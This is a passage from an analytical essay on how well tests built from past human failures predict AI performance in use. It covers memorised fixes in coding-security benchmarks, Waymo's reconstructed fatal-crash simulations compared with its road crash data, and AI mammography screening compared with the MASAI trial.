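After the recheck, Opus 4.8's score in the framework Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5% for working and secure solutions, and from 80.7% to 73.7% for working ones. Recall doesn't explain the whole drop, because Endor Labs corrected a scoring error at the same time. The old method counted how many tests had failed without checking which ones, so a solution could count as secure even though it failed the security test. Some setups scored higher after the recheck, including GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's framework Codex, which rose by 4.5 points to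 21.8%.

Deciding whether a model remembered a fix requires judgment. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) describes a procedure in which a program flags solutions that closely resemble the developer's fix, contain the same comments or pass a test that is nearly impossible to pass by guessing. The program also searches the agent's log for lookups. A language model then reads the log of each flagged solution and decides whether the agent worked independently.

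A model can independently write a fix identical to the developer's. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the developer's fix character for character, but the fix was only two lines long and the surrounding code determined every name in it. The review cleared the agent with high confidence.

The Django password check was less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the timing flaw by running the slow calculation on a random string, as Django's own fix does. The review cleared the model with medium confidence, partly because its code comments were worded differently from Django's and didn't mention the old bug report that Django's comment cites. Compagna argues that there is essentially one correct way to write this protection, which seems too strong because hashing a fixed string would also even out the timing. But Django's code already generated random strings of the same length for another purpose, so the model could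 have taken the idea from there.

Different wording doesn't rule out recall either, because an agent can start from a remembered fix and write it differently. By September 2026, Endor Labs was also looking for this pattern, which accounted for 12 of the 17 violations that Compagna reported for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Counting remembered solutions

The table shows recent SusVibes scores with recalled solutions removed. The November figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, and the September figures come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

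| Setup | Working | Working and secure | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | November |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | September |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | September |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | September |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | September |

Endor Labs still revises the scores. By November it put Fable 5.1 at 36.9%, the same as Fable 5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 23.5% in July, and Haynes doesn't explain the lower figure.

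Endor Labs counts a recalled solution as a failure, but it also publishes scores that count recalled solutions as passes. Evaluators could instead exclude the tasks a model remembered, and they can calculate that score from the published percentages, which correspond to 179 scored tasks.

| Model in Claude Code | Secure, recall counted as a pass | Secure, recall counted as a failure | Secure, recalled tasks left out |
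|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 39.7% |
| Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 23.5% |

Opus 5 scores five points above Fable 5.1, five points below it or almost the same, depending on how we treat tasks whose fix the model remembered. Counting those tasks as passes assumes that the model would have solved them anyway, and counting them as failures assumes that it would not. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but the remaining tasks may be harder or easier than the ones removed, and each model is then scored on a different set of tasks.

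The choice matters most for Fable 5.2, because Endor Labs removed 63 of its solutions as recalled, so its low score for working code isn't evidence that it writes worse code than Fable 5.1. Only 179 of the 200 tasks were scored, so at least 42 of the removed solutions were for scored tasks. If Endor Labs left those tasks out, Fable 5.2's security score would be at least 48%, well above Fable 5.1's.

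### How memory can lower a score

Contamination can also make a model look worse, because the flawed code may have been public for years before anyone fixed it. The training data for a model trained in early 2024 could have included many copies of Django's flawed password check but none of the repaired version. Old releases and copies in other projects also stay online after a fix. The experiments on simple bugs found that training on a bug makes a model more likely to write it.

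Legal tasks have the same problem. If a court overrules a precedent after a model's training data ends, every discussion of the precedent in that data may describe it as good law.

Suppose a model would pass 30 of 100 security tasks if it had memorized nothing relevant. But it has memorized the fix for 20 of the tasks, so it passes all 20 instead of the expected six. For another 20, it has memorized only the flawed code, so it fails all 20 instead of passing six. Its score is 38%, eight points higher than it would be without memorization.

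The evaluators then switch to 100 equally difficult tasks whose fixes appeared after the model's training. The model can't have memorized these fixes, but it has memorized the flawed code for 40 of the tasks and fails them all. It would otherwise be expected to pass 12 of those 40, so its score of 18% is 12 points too low. Memorized fixes had inflated the old score of 38% by eight points, but the fall to 18% makes the inflation look like 20 points.

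Real models won't always reproduce what they remember, so the effect is probably smaller than in this example, though its size is uncertain. A test with unseen fixes may still be contaminated.

### Failures that happened after training

The most direct way to prevent recall of a fix is to use failures discovered after the model's training ended. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) does this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The existing test, EVMBench, used 120 vulnerabilities from 40 past code audits. About 36 of those audits were from before August 2025, so the training data of models released later may include the reports.

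Peng and colleagues added 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026. Developers don't always disclose when a model's training data ends, so the researchers used the release date instead, which is cautious because training data has to exist before the release. They then tested whether agents could find the vulnerability behind each theft and whether they could exploit it in an isolated copy of the blockchain.

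| | Older audit findings | Later thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 120 | 22 |
| Best detection score | 47.5% | 65.0% (13 of 20 graded) |
| Best exploitation score | 61.1% | 0% (none of 110 attempts) |

If memory had raised the detection scores on the older tasks, scores on the newer ones should have been lower, all else being equal. They were higher, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Each newer task had a single serious flaw that an attacker had already found, and six of the 22 flaws were so clear that all or nearly all the agents found them. With only 20 graded tasks, the 95% range for the best score is also wide, roughly 43% to 82%.

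The drop to zero in exploitation is just as hard to interpret. The older test gave partial credit, while the new one required a profitable attack under conditions closer to a live system. Memory may have helped on the older tasks, but the stricter test alone could explain the drop.

Rankings also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools ranked second of 26 setups at detection on the older tasks, but last of the eight for which Peng and colleagues report results on the newer tasks. Whatever caused the change, a team choosing a model from the older results alone might have chosen badly.

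Peng and colleagues call their new tasks contamination-free, which is true of the thefts and the reports on them, since neither existed when the models were trained. But their rules require only the theft to be recent, so the contract's flawed code could have been public during training.

### What a date cutoff selects

A date cutoff changes which failures can be sampled, because a failure has to be noticed and documented quickly to qualify. Peng and colleagues ran their experiments from February 28 to March 8, so each theft became a usable task within about three weeks of happening. They could not include a theft whose cause took months to understand, or a flaw that no attacker had found yet.

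The size of this effect depends on how much faster people find some errors than others. Suppose developers make 100 obvious security mistakes and 100 subtle ones. They find 60 of the obvious ones and five of the subtle ones within a year, and 90 and 45 within ten years. An AI system avoids 80% of the obvious mistakes and 30% of the subtle ones.

| Tasks built from | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | AI score |
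|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found within ten years | 90 | 45 | 63% |
| Mistakes found within one year | 60 | 5 | 76% |

The score rises by 13 points although the AI system is no better. This difference could hide contamination. If recalling fixes raised the system's score on the older tasks from 63% to 76%, the two tests would give the same result, and evaluators might conclude that memory had made no difference.

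Evaluators can require that the mistake happened after the model's training cutoff. The flawed code then can't be in the training data, but the tasks include only errors that people found quickly. If evaluators instead require only that the fix came after the cutoff, they can include a flaw from 2015 that developers repaired last month, but the model may have been trained on the flawed code.

A fairer comparison would match the older and newer tasks on how quickly people found the mistakes. If the new tasks come from mistakes found within a year, the older tasks should too. Any remaining difference in scores would then be better evidence of recall, although this rule would leave fewer tasks.

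Choosing thefts that happened after a model's training cutoff also works only temporarily. Once developers train a new model on data that includes these 22 thefts, evaluators need more recent ones. Even recent tasks need a closed test environment, because an agent with internet access can look up a fix published after the cutoff.

### Sealed tasks and rewritten code

Keeping a task secret protects the answer only if the failure is also secret. Hiding a SusVibes task, for example, would not remove Django's fix from the internet. A company could build secret tasks from its own unpublished outages or code reviews, which would also cover failures missing from public records. But the results would reflect that company's mistakes and might not apply elsewhere.

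Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can't inspect a sealed test, and SWE-bench Verified suggests that even several expert reviews can miss serious flaws. Another option is to write entirely new tasks. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Newly invented tasks are also no longer based on a human failure.

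Compagna proposes renaming variables, reorganizing files and changing comments so that a model no longer recognizes the project, while keeping the security problem the same. Endor Labs and the SusVibes team were still exploring this in June 2026. Each rewritten project would need to be checked again to confirm that it runs and that its tests still distinguish flawed code from fixed code. A model might also recognize the problem despite the new names, since models can recall the idea of a fix without its wording.

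Evaluators could also use rewriting to help measure recall, by running the same model on both versions of the tasks. Suppose its score falls from 40% on the original tasks to 30% on the rewritten ones. Part of the drop might be because the rewritten code is awkward to read. To check, the evaluators could rewrite some tasks whose fixes the model can't have seen. If its score on those falls by three points, recall probably accounts for about seven points of the ten-point drop.

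### Planted flaws

A flaw newly inserted into real software has no published fix for a model to remember. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built 250 tasks by inserting new vulnerabilities into open-source projects that had real recorded ones. The agent gets the project and a description of the threats to it, and has to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they are. It has no internet access. Programs then check that known attacks fail and that the software still works.

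The researchers also made sure that the published fix for the project's original vulnerability would not pass, so an agent that recognizes the project and writes the fix from memory fails. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, repairing 67.1% of tasks on an average attempt.

This score can't be compared directly with the 30% to 40% that leading agents reach on SusVibes. CWE-bench agents know they are looking for security flaws, while SusVibes agents are writing a feature and have only a general reminder to be careful. The flaws in CWE-bench are also planted, and the researchers chose them to cover 185 types of weakness. Like other artificial errors, they don't show which mistakes developers make or whether an agent repeats those mistakes.

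Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of the tasks and kept 150 secret. The 11 models they tested scored about the same on both sets, with an average absolute difference of 2.7 points. Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public tasks and 67.0% on the secret ones. These small gaps provide a baseline for later models, whose training data may include the public tasks and their solutions. If a future model scores 85% on the public tasks and 70% on the secret ones, recall will be a likely explanation.

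## Driving and breast screening: tests on human failures compared with later results

Researchers can compare a system's score on past human failures with its later record only in fields where somebody counts ordinary cases as well as failures, such as driving and breast screening. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, simulated its system in old fatal crashes and has since published crash rates for more than 170 million miles without a human driver. In Sweden, researchers ran an AI system on the earlier scans of women whose cancer had appeared between screenings. A randomized trial with more than 100,000 women later tested a newer version of the same product.

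### Waymo in reconstructed fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo already ran a taxi service in the area, so the crashes came from roads like those its vehicles would use. The researchers obtained records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. Their system could replace only an ordinary passenger vehicle on a road that Waymo had mapped, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or less. That left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles.

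An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo's software then replaced one driver at a time. In some runs it replaced the initiator, who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. In others it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move.

If the original driver had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would reach the intersection later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore usually timed the approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle never braked or swerved, which often made the task harder than it would be in reality. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

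| Role | Vehicles | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind. In the four crashes that became less severe, the size of the reduction varied widely. The estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37% in one and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

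Waymo told the public that its system had avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. A reader could easily conclude that Waymo's vehicles would prevent nearly all fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues, however, warned against treating their results as a full estimate of the system's effect on safety.

Waymo's system avoided every crash in the initiator role by not doing what the original drivers had done, which was to run a red light, drift out of their lane or turn in front of oncoming traffic. This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because most human drivers would also have stopped at those lights on most days, just as a second developer would avoid many of the first one's mistakes.

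The responder results are more informative because someone else created the danger. Waymo later compared its system's results with those of a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, which simulates how a second person would have handled the same conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, Waymo's system removed 93% of the serious injury risk and the attentive-driver model removed 84%. An attentive person could therefore have achieved most of the improvement over the original drivers, although Waymo's system left less than half as much risk as the model did.

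This baseline covers only part of the task. According to *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated*, Waymo's page on the comparison, the human model starts each conflict with the same behavior as Waymo's system, including its speed. It therefore represents an attentive person who had been driving like a Waymo until the danger appeared. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder from behind.

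### Waymo's crash rates on the road

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest of Waymo's comparisons to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. It compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates in eleven categories of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

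Waymo has since applied the same methods to 170.7 million miles, driven through December 2025. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 92% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 38 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% range of roughly 77% to 98%.

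In the simulation, Waymo's system avoided 84 of 91 crashes, or 92%. This matches the 92% on the road partly by luck, since the simulation used old fatal crashes, while the road figure covers new crashes that caused serious injury or death. Comparing the results by type of crash tells us more.

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction on the road |
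|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 66 | 5 | 92% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 46 | 2 | 96% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 102 | 57 | 44% |

In the simulation, Waymo's system did well in almost every category except collisions where another driver hit it from behind, and the same was true on the road. This is some evidence that the test measured something real, but the result was easy to predict without a simulation, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it.

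The test poorly predicted how common each type of crash would be. Front-to-rear crashes made up five of the 91 simulations but nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes on the road. One reason is that the test used fatal crashes, and front-to-rear crashes are less often fatal. Another is that Waymo avoided most of the other types, so front-to-rear crashes made up a larger share of the total.

Waymo compiles its own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can check them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a scrape from a parking gate, so Teoh and colleagues read every report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.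 They then compared Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' rate in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25% to 40% |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 9% | 2% to 37% |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 60% | 35% to 103% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 39% | 26% to 59% |
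| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 15% | 6% to 40% |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 119% | 38% to 369% |

The two rows on front-to-rear crashes cover only those with two vehicles. The figure for cyclists rests on three crashes and could reflect chance.

Teoh and colleagues found an overall reduction of 68%, which is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81%. That is partly because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed fell by 83%.

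The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it shows how people drive on average, not how well a careful person could drive. It also includes older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

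There is less agreement about whether results from the Phoenix area, where the old crashes happened, apply to other cities. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only a 35% reduction in San Francisco. In Waymo's data on injury crashes, the reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two comparisons use different kinds of crash and adjust differently for where in each city the vehicles drove.

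Despite these disputes, the road data include the far more numerous trips on which people drive safely, which the simulation left out. If Waymo's vehicles often crashed on such trips, the rates would include those crashes.

### Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare

The Chandler test used only fatal crashes, and nobody can yet say how Waymo's fatal crash rate compares with people's. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. They found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo in the fleet's first 50 million miles. At the human rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and have none about a third of the time.

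More driving has only slightly improved the evidence on fatal crashes. Human drivers would be in about four fatal crashes over 170.7 million miles. If Waymo's vehicles were in one or two, that would be compatible with either a large reduction or none. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to test for a difference, and for now it cites the Chandler simulation as evidence of potential.

Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute for deaths, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But they might understate the risk of death if a system avoided most serious crashes and occasionally caused an exceptionally severe one. Three serious crashes are too few to rule that out.

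### Crashes that old records don't contain

Another objection to the Chandler test is that crashes between human drivers cannot include the crashes that only self-driving cars would have. Scanlon and colleagues accept this, noting that an automated system may fail in ways that people do not, and that other drivers may misread its intentions or behave differently around it. Some of the original crashes might also not have happened if a Waymo had replaced one of the drivers. For example, a driver may have misjudged a left turn only because the oncoming car was speeding, which a Waymo is designed not to do.

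Crash reports provide some evidence that automated vehicles have a different mix of crash types from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort reports from every US operator of automated vehicles into the categories that the government uses for human crashes. The main comparison covers 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, limited to those serious enough to resemble police-reported crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human crashes, and single-vehicle crashes were also much less common.

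Driverless cars were also far more often stationary at the time of the crash. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When two vehicles' paths crossed at an intersection, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. A test built from human crashes would therefore contain few cases of a driver clipping a stopped car, although these are common among driverless cars' crashes. Jang's comparison covers only the mix of crashes, so it doesn't show whether these cases happen more often per mile.

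The best-known example on the road involved Cruise, a rival of Waymo. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Teoh and colleagues count this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down self-driving programs. Human drivers have dragged people too, but the Chandler test would have left out a crash like this even if it had been in the records, because Scanlon and colleagues simulated only the first two parties to collide, and the Cruise car was the third.

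Other failures were missing because of where and when the test makers looked. The Chandler test drew on ten years of fatal crashes in one desert suburb, and every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road. Waymo later suspended its service in Atlanta because its robotaxis could not handle floods, according to a headline carried by Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). People also get into trouble in floods, so a larger collection of human failures could have included the problem.

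So far these examples have not outweighed the crashes Waymo avoids, since its overall crash rates include any new kinds of crash its vehicles have had. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the simulation alone, and it is stronger for a company that publishes no mileage.

### AI on the earlier scans of women with interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that is diagnosed after a woman's screening scan appeared normal and before her next screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier scans of 461 consecutive women diagnosed with such cancers at four sites in southern Sweden from 2013 to 2017, and could analyze 429. Two radiologists had normally read each scan originally.

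The AI system, Transpara, gives every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of ordinary screening scans receive each score. Transpara gave 143 of the 429 scans (33%) a score of 10, compared with about 43 expected from random scoring.

Radiologists could not have found all of those cancers at screening. Two experienced breast radiologists reviewed the scans knowing that every woman had developed cancer. They judged that 260 of the cancers (61%) had not been visible at screening, 113 had shown signs too subtle to count as missed, and 56 (13%) had been missed or misread. Lång and colleagues note that reviewers who know they are looking at cancers tend to find more misses, so 13% may be too high.

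So by the foresight standard, most of these cases were not human errors. A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), similarly found no visible sign of cancer on the earlier scans of 82 out of 119 women (69%).

Lång and colleagues counted a cancer as potentially preventable only if the AI gave the scan a high score, the cancer was visible in retrospect and the AI marked the right place.

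| Condition | Cancers | Share of all 429 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan scored 10 | 143 | 33.3% |
| Cancer also visible in retrospect | 96 | 22.4% |
| AI also marked the right place | 83 | 19.3% |

The potential reduction of 19.3% assumes that every woman with a score of 10 is sent for further tests, which would mean recalling about 10% of those screened. The Swedish program recalled about 3%. With a stricter threshold that recalled 4%, the potential reduction fell to 11.2%, and with one that recalled 1%, to 4.7%.

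Later software flagged more interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, but one AI model did not improve on them between versions 1.7 and 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which used scans from Norway's screening program, reports that version 1.7 gave the top score to 45.0% of interval cancers and version 2.1 to 44.5%. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%.

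Lång and colleagues suggested that AI could prevent at most 19% of interval cancers, and they called this a theoretical estimate. The figures of 33% and 45% do not measure the share of interval cancers that AI would prevent.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the idea in Sweden's national screening program. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of equal size.

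In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, Transpara 1.7 scored the scans first. One radiologist then read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings as they read.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
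| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates and the last row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The rates in the table imply that the share of cancers found at screening rose from about 74% to about 81%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which false positives (women called back for tests who turn out not to have cancer) made up 1.5% of each group. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

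Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be chance. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives a 95% range from roughly 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it did.

Some of the more dangerous kinds of interval cancer fell by more than the total. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumors and 27% fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive. These percentages are even less certain than the overall figure because they are based on fewer cancers.

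The trial result is compatible with the 19% reduction that Lång and colleagues estimated and with no reduction, but it makes a 45% reduction very unlikely. Anyone who assumed that AI would prevent every interval cancer with a top score would have expected far too large a reduction.

### Why flagging a cancer is not preventing one

A flag helps a woman only if several other things also happen. The cancer has to be visible for the radiologist to confirm it. Lång and colleagues describe a woman of 56 whose scan scored 8.5. The AI didn't mark the area where her cancer later grew, and the reviewers could see nothing there even in retrospect. Sixteen months later she had an aggressive tumor 27 millimeters across. Some cancers grow so quickly that neither a human nor an AI could have found them on the earlier scan.

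The radiologist must also act on the flag. Dismissing a flag is usually right, because only about 44 of every 1,000 scans with a score of 10 are from women with cancer. A radiologist who has seen dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one, especially if the signs are faint. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists did not always recall women whose cancers the software had marked correctly.

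Finally, the follow-up tests have to find the cancer. Suppose radiologists recalled 60% of the 83 women whose visible cancers the AI had marked in the right place, and follow-up tests found the cancer in 80% of those recalled. Screening would then find about 40 of the 429 cancers early, or 9%, although the AI had given a top score to 33%.

Lång and colleagues asked what AI might add to the work of two radiologists, but in MASAI the AI also replaced the second radiologist for every scan that scored below 10. Those scans had one fewer person looking for cancer, which could have offset some of the benefit from the flags. Interval cancers did not increase, which is a good result for a method that needed so much less reading.

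AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed until the next screening or later. The expert panel writes that most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign that finding them was useful. A test made only of interval cancers could not have predicted this benefit, because it would have left out most of the women who gained from the AI.

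### What two cases can show about the method

The breast-screening results show that the share of past failures an AI system flags can be much larger than the share of failures it later prevents. The driving results are evidence that tests on past failures can still be informative, since Waymo's system did best and worst in broadly the same types of crash in simulation and on the road.

The driving and breast screening comparisons can't show how often a good test score leads to good results in use, partly because both systems got far enough for someone to measure those results. Suppose ten companies' cars get excellent scores on tests built from old crashes. Five then drive badly in private trials and never open a service, while the other five open services and have good safety records. Anyone who looks only at the services that opened will find that every company with an excellent score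 had a good record, when the true proportion was half.

Software updates also make the comparison less direct. The Chandler simulation used Waymo's software from February 2021, but the company drove most of its miles years later with newer versions. Lång and colleagues tested version 1.5 of Transpara, while MASAI used version 1.7. If a later result is better than the test result, the test may have understated the product's performance, or the product may have improved.

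The two cases also differ in ways that could explain why one test seems to have been a better guide. Waymo's system acts by itself, whereas the screening software advises a radiologist who can ignore it. Most of the original drivers had made real mistakes, but most of the interval cancers had been invisible. The screening trial measured the same outcome as the earlier test, while the road data still provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most.

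A fairer trial of the method would score many systems on past failures before any of the systems were used, and then measure the same outcome for all of them, including those that never reach the public.

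## What a score says about deployment risk

Zhao and colleagues carry their results over to everyday programming. If users accept code once it passes functional tests, they write, then "around 80% of the time" it will leave security vulnerabilities in the project. The number comes from SusVibes, where 79.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions in the framework SWE-agent had a security flaw. Applying it to everyday use requires five premises:

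1. Everyday requests resemble the tasks in SusVibes.
2. The surrounding code leads agents into mistakes as often as it does in SusVibes.
3. People use agents that write code no more securely than Claude 4 Sonnet did.
4. They accept any code that passes functional tests.
5. The security tests correctly identify the flawed solutions.

### Testing the premises

The premise about requests is the weakest. Every SusVibes task asks for a feature that a developer once wrote insecurely, but users often want something else. In the almost 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, 12.1% of requests were mainly for new code. Users more often wanted to understand existing code (18.2%), and they asked for debugging about as often as for new code.

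In the same data, commits that relied on the agent to write the code drew 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines. At that rate, solutions of 175 lines, the SusVibes average, would draw roughly one warning for every 12 solutions. The true figure could be much higher, because a general scanner misses many flaws that a targeted security test would catch. Still, the gap between one in 12 and 80% is too large to assume that the 80% carries over to deployment.

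An agent has no single flaw rate that applies to every project, because the rate also depends on the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues had agents write 96 new web applications in repositories that already contained unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both working and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications. In their experiment on C and C++ projects, where similar code already existed, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was ten times as large.

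Claude 4 Sonnet is also an old model. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the Endor Labs leaderboard imply that about 57% of its working solutions failed the security tests, which is still poor but lower than 80%.

It is harder to judge how closely users check the code. In SWE-chat, users interrupted, corrected or rejected the agent's work after about half of their prompts, and only 59% of the agents' code ended up in a commit. These figures may reflect complaints about features that didn't work rather than careful supervision. Someone can reject three versions of a login page because of their layout and then accept a fourth that leaks usernames.

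The security tests can err in either direction, since they reject some secure solutions and miss any flaw other than the recorded one.

The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that when this 2025 agent rewrote a feature that a developer had once got wrong, its working code usually had a security flaw.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

People use scores like this one to support claims of very different strength. The table orders six of them and gives the additional evidence each needs.

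| Claim | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One case that others can reproduce |
| Model A repeats it less often than model B | Both models' results on the same tasks, under the same conditions, with enough tasks to rule out chance |
| The agent fails a certain share of such tasks | Checked reference answers, a check for recalled fixes, and a precise account of which tasks count |
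| The agent fails a certain share of ordinary tasks | Results on a random sample of ordinary work, including tasks that people got right |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes than people | People's error rate on the same kind of ordinary work, with the same method of counting |
| Using the agent causes a certain amount of harm | The number of uses, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the frequency and cost of the harm from the rest |

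A test built from past failures is excellent evidence for the weakest claim, that an agent can make a certain kind of mistake. A single insecure password check on the Django task proves that the agent can write one, no matter how anyone chose the task.

Comparing two models takes more care than test makers usually give it. Of the 445 tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Yet leads can be small. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet in the SusVibes security scores was only two tasks out of 186. It is better to count the tasks that only one of the two models passed than to compare total scores. If one model alone passes 12 tasks and the other alone passes 10, chance could easily explain the difference, but it would produce a gap as large as 30 to 10 only about 0.2% of the time.

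The largest step is inferring a rate in ordinary use from a rate on such tasks, because a task set chosen from human failures leaves out the tasks that people got right. Three statistical methods can help with this inference.

### Reweighting by task type

Suppose a company expects an agent to make 10,000 code changes next year. It estimates from its records that its own developers would introduce a security flaw in 40 of those changes, 10 involving access control and 30 involving file handling. The company tests the agent on 100 published tasks that other developers had failed.

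| Type of task | Tasks in the test | Agent failed | Failure rate | Expected human failures at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 75 | 45 | 60% | 10 |
| File handling | 25 | 5 | 20% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50% | 40 |

The agent fails half of the test, but three-quarters of the test concerns access control and only a quarter of the company's problems do. Reweighting replaces the test's mix with the company's:

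reweighted rate = sum over all types of (share of that type in use × failure rate on that type)

This gives (25% × 60%) + (75% × 20%) = 30%. The agent would repeat about 12 of the 40 human mistakes, not 20.

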